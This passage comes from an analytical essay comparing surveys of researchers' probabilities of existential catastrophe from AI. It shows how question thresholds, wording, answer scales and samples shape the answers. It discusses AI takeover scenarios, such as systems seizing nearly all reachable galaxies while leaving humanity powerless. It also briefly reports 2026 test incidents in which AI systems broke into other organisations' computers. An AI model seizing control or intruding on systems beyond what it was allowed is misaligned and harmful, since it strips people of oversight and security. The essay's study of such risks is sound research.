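Another respondent gave 50% to the question about AI systems, but suggested 15% on a narrower reading. The narrower reading excluded cases where we fall far short of the best future because we never build advanced AI, which we might need to get close to it. The difference in reading alone accounts for the drop of 35 percentage points, which is twice the gap between the averages of the two surveys.

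The most pessimistic respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, mentioned a remote possibility that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, "orders of magnitude less" than they could have had, but still counted such a future as drastically worse. Moving the threshold from 10% to 90% would hardly change this respondent's answers, but it might greatly change the answer of the person who compromised on 20%.

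We can't tell how common either case was, because most respondents didn't say how large a loss they had in mind. Bensinger also noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities left more comments.

In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his research question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did so.

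### Why a similar survey found lower probabilities

The 75 respondents to a survey by Clarke and colleagues gave a mean probability of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

The survey's question covered misuse and poor use of AI as well as accidents. One of the people who ran the survey pointed out that the broader scope should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. This makes the gap harder to explain.

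The wording may have worked in the other direction. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", even if the two are meant to be equivalent. Some respondents may also have taken the second phrase to mean extinction, despite the definition they were given. Either would mean that people applied a higher threshold in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. This is plausible, since Aird and Bensinger had studied the definitions and still disagreed about whether a 10% loss qualified.

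The surveys also reached different people. Five of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The MIRI group's mean answer to his question about AI systems was 80%. Leaving out those five lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%.

Some MIRI staff may have left their affiliation blank. If we exclude everyone who did so, along with those who listed MIRI, the mean falls to 28%, fairly close to the other survey's, but the median is still 26%, compared with 10% in the other survey. MIRI respondents therefore explain part of the gap between the means but little of the gap between the medians.

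The rest of the two samples differed too. Clarke and colleagues left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added many smaller organisations, several of which work mainly on policy or on other risks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, answers to a survey from 2012–2014 varied by field, from around 20% among people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI to around 7% among people in ordinary technical research. But OpenAI's respondents had a mean of only 21% in Bensinger's survey, so including them can't have raised his average.

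The answer scale may be another cause. Bensinger let people write any probability, whereas Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that respondents would infer from so many fine distinctions among low numbers that low answers were normal. Someone who took the middle of the list as a typical view would have started from 20%. The list also began with the low numbers, though he doubted that this mattered much.

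Another suggestion was that people give lower estimates when their names are attached. That might explain why the anonymous answers to Bensinger's survey were higher than many published estimates, but not why earlier anonymous surveys also got lower estimates than his.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point gap between the two means. Even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the difference would be less than six points. This calculation treats the respondents as random samples of the same group, which they weren't.

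These two surveys differed in scale, wording and respondents, so we can't say how much of the 17-point gap came from each, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to different thresholds. Researchers could easily test the effects of the scale and the wording by giving half of the respondents one version and half the other.

### Surveys published in 2026

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest recent survey on outcomes like these. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, or in one leading journal, how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024.

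Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. In the 2023 round, the mean answer to the same question was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to choose round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few answers change. With the three versions of the latest question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, just enough to make that the median. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did, depending on the version. The mean, which doesn't jump like this, rose by about two percentage points.

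The survey has other limits. It went to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The answers were more than 18 months old at publication and came before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

The word "similarly" in the survey question matters most for where the threshold lies. AI Impacts added disempowerment to include outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some people are still alive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The survey question would probably cover a future in which AI systems took every galaxy but one and kept humans like zoo animals,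 but it wouldn't cover one in which people kept 90% of the galaxies and ran their own affairs.

A smaller survey from February 2026 shows how differently people can understand disempowerment. The organisers of a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety asked beforehand for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", from any cause. Among the 59 people who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

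The survey covered extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, but some respondents separated them in their comments. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was significantly likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. A third took disempowerment to mean that few or none of our values would survive.

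A respondent using the first of these readings might count a takeover that lost only 5% of the future's value as disempowerment, while one using the third would not. The 25% median therefore combines answers about losses near 100% with answers that may include much smaller losses.

Critics of the summit survey also questioned who had been invited. One attendee said that the organisers chose people partly because they shared certain views, then circulated essays promoting some of the priorities the survey asked about. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. The survey is still a useful record of what this group believes, but the choice of group may account for much of the difference between its results and AI Impacts'.

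*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme example. It asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers in 2023 had given a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk, answered more than two years later, and selected a range as their answer. Any of these differences could hide the effect of a change in threshold.

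### Questions that count deaths

Forecasters often prefer to ask how many people will die, because everyone can agree afterwards on the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

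Participants in the tournament estimated the risk of both catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among experts and 2.1% among superforecasters.

Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, individual forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Differences in threshold can't explain this range, since everyone was forecasting the same event.

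The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it recently asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports median estimates of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 among the experts, and 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years among the superforecasters.

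The expert median for 2100 is less than half what it was in the 2022 tournament, while the superforecasters' is slightly higher. The fall in the expert median is poor evidence that experts have become less worried, because the panel has different experts and its question counts only deaths that AI causes directly. When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their probabilities roughly doubled.

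*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, used a much lower threshold. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 if society carried on as usual, and gave five of them more than 10% even if society took practical precautions.

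None of these death counts measures a loss of potential. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. Either would be a disaster, but civilisation might recover. If recovery from the larger one delayed space settlement by a thousand years and changed nothing else, humanity would lose about one in 5 million of the reachable galaxies. That is far below every proposed threshold for an existential catastrophe.

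Counting deaths also misses takeovers that spare people. Someone who expected AI systems to take every distant galaxy but leave Earth alone could, without contradiction, answer 0% to the panel's question and 100% to Bensinger's.

One commenter on the summit survey put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt's view that a takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Together these imply about a 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction, though the deaths might come much later, since Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover. If value is linear in resources and the AI systems waste theirs, a question about extinction would miss about three quarters of this person's probability of existential catastrophe.

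The same caution applies to the estimates that AI researchers made public in September 2026, after a colleague left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, in Nautilus, reports several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence at about 50%. If Hubinger and Irving also expect takeovers that leave people alive, their probabilities of existential catastrophe are higher than these.

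Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, whose estimate of astronomical waste was discussed earlier, as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible" loss of control very soon. An irreversible loss of control is closer to a permanent loss of value than a death count is, but the quotation includes no estimate of how much value would be lost.

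The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to resolve their differences by talking. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The organisers also asked about other bad outcomes, such as the death of half the population or a fall in typical life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, and reported that a very large gap remained when they used a less extreme outcome. This suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do, not about which losses to call existential.

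The table compares the main results. Its last column applies each question to a future in which AI systems take all but one of the reachable galaxies and leave humanity alive but powerless.

| Survey | What it asked about | Median | Mean | Would the one-galaxy future count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future, because AI systems didn't do what people intended | 30% | 40% | Yes, if value is linear |
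| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% | Yes, if value is linear |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% | Probably |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% | Yes, if it happened by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100 | 5% | not given | No |
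| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2.4% | not given | No |

The questions that count deaths have the lowest medians in the table. This may be because many people think AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, or because the institute's panel is less worried than the people in the other rows. We can't tell which from the table.

### Objections to asking for a probability

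Some critics think asking researchers for the probability of human extinction is misleading. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey. The article reports a complaint that attention to speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty and other concerns. They instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

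This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of human extinction and still worry most about something they expect next year. The 3% may also slightly understate concern about AI takeover, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. Their survey is better evidence than AI Impacts' of what researchers think about day to day, but worse evidence of the numbers they give when asked.

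It is harder to say whether the number means much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that different framings of a question can produce substantially different answers. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers thought machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave 2098. A gap of 56 years between the answers to two such similar questions makes it hard to trust a difference of five or ten percentage points between two surveys about catastrophe.

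A more worrying result comes from 2023 research on extinction that AI Impacts discusses. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

Grace replies that this has happened only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. She also doubts that people who say 5% really mean a tiny fraction of 1%, since 0% or 1% would be a more natural way to say that. Both replies are reasonable, but if the effect turned out to be common, it would be far larger than any plausible effect of moving the threshold from 10% to 90%.

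She has better evidence against the charge that worried people were more likely to answer the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

### A survey at several thresholds

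None of these surveys included a question about how likely the future was to lose more than a stated share of its value. In 2021, Zhang proposed asking the same people this question for several shares between 1% and 99%, but a search in October 2026 found no such survey.

We therefore can't say how far the threshold changes the probabilities people give. AI Impacts' mean of 18.3% might stay almost the same or fall by half if the question asked about losing more than 90% of the future's value, and it might rise slightly or severalfold if the question asked about losing more than 10%. Bensinger's belief that most AI catastrophes would destroy over 98% of the future's value is also untested. The tournament's two levels don't help, because both are defined by numbers of deaths.

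AI Impacts already gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, which would address Zhang's worry that earlier answers would influence later ones. If it split about 1,500 respondents among Zhang's five thresholds, each group would have about 300 people. If the standard deviation were 24 percentage points, as it was at the summit, the difference between any two group means would have a standard error of about two points. A drop of five points or more between the 10% and 90% thresholds would probably be detectable. Splitting Bensinger's 44 respondents the same way would have left about nine in each group, and a standard error of more than 11 points.

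Asking random groups about different thresholds would show how the average probability changes with the threshold, but not how each person's probability changes. Still, if the average barely fell between thresholds of 10% and 90%, hardly anyone could expect a loss between those sizes, because nobody's probability can rise as the threshold does.

Respondents would also need a common baseline for measuring the loss. Those who disagree about whether value grows linearly with the number of galaxies would also report different losses for the same future. A survey could reduce this second problem by asking separately what share of the reachable galaxies humanity will lose and what share of the future's value that loss would remove.
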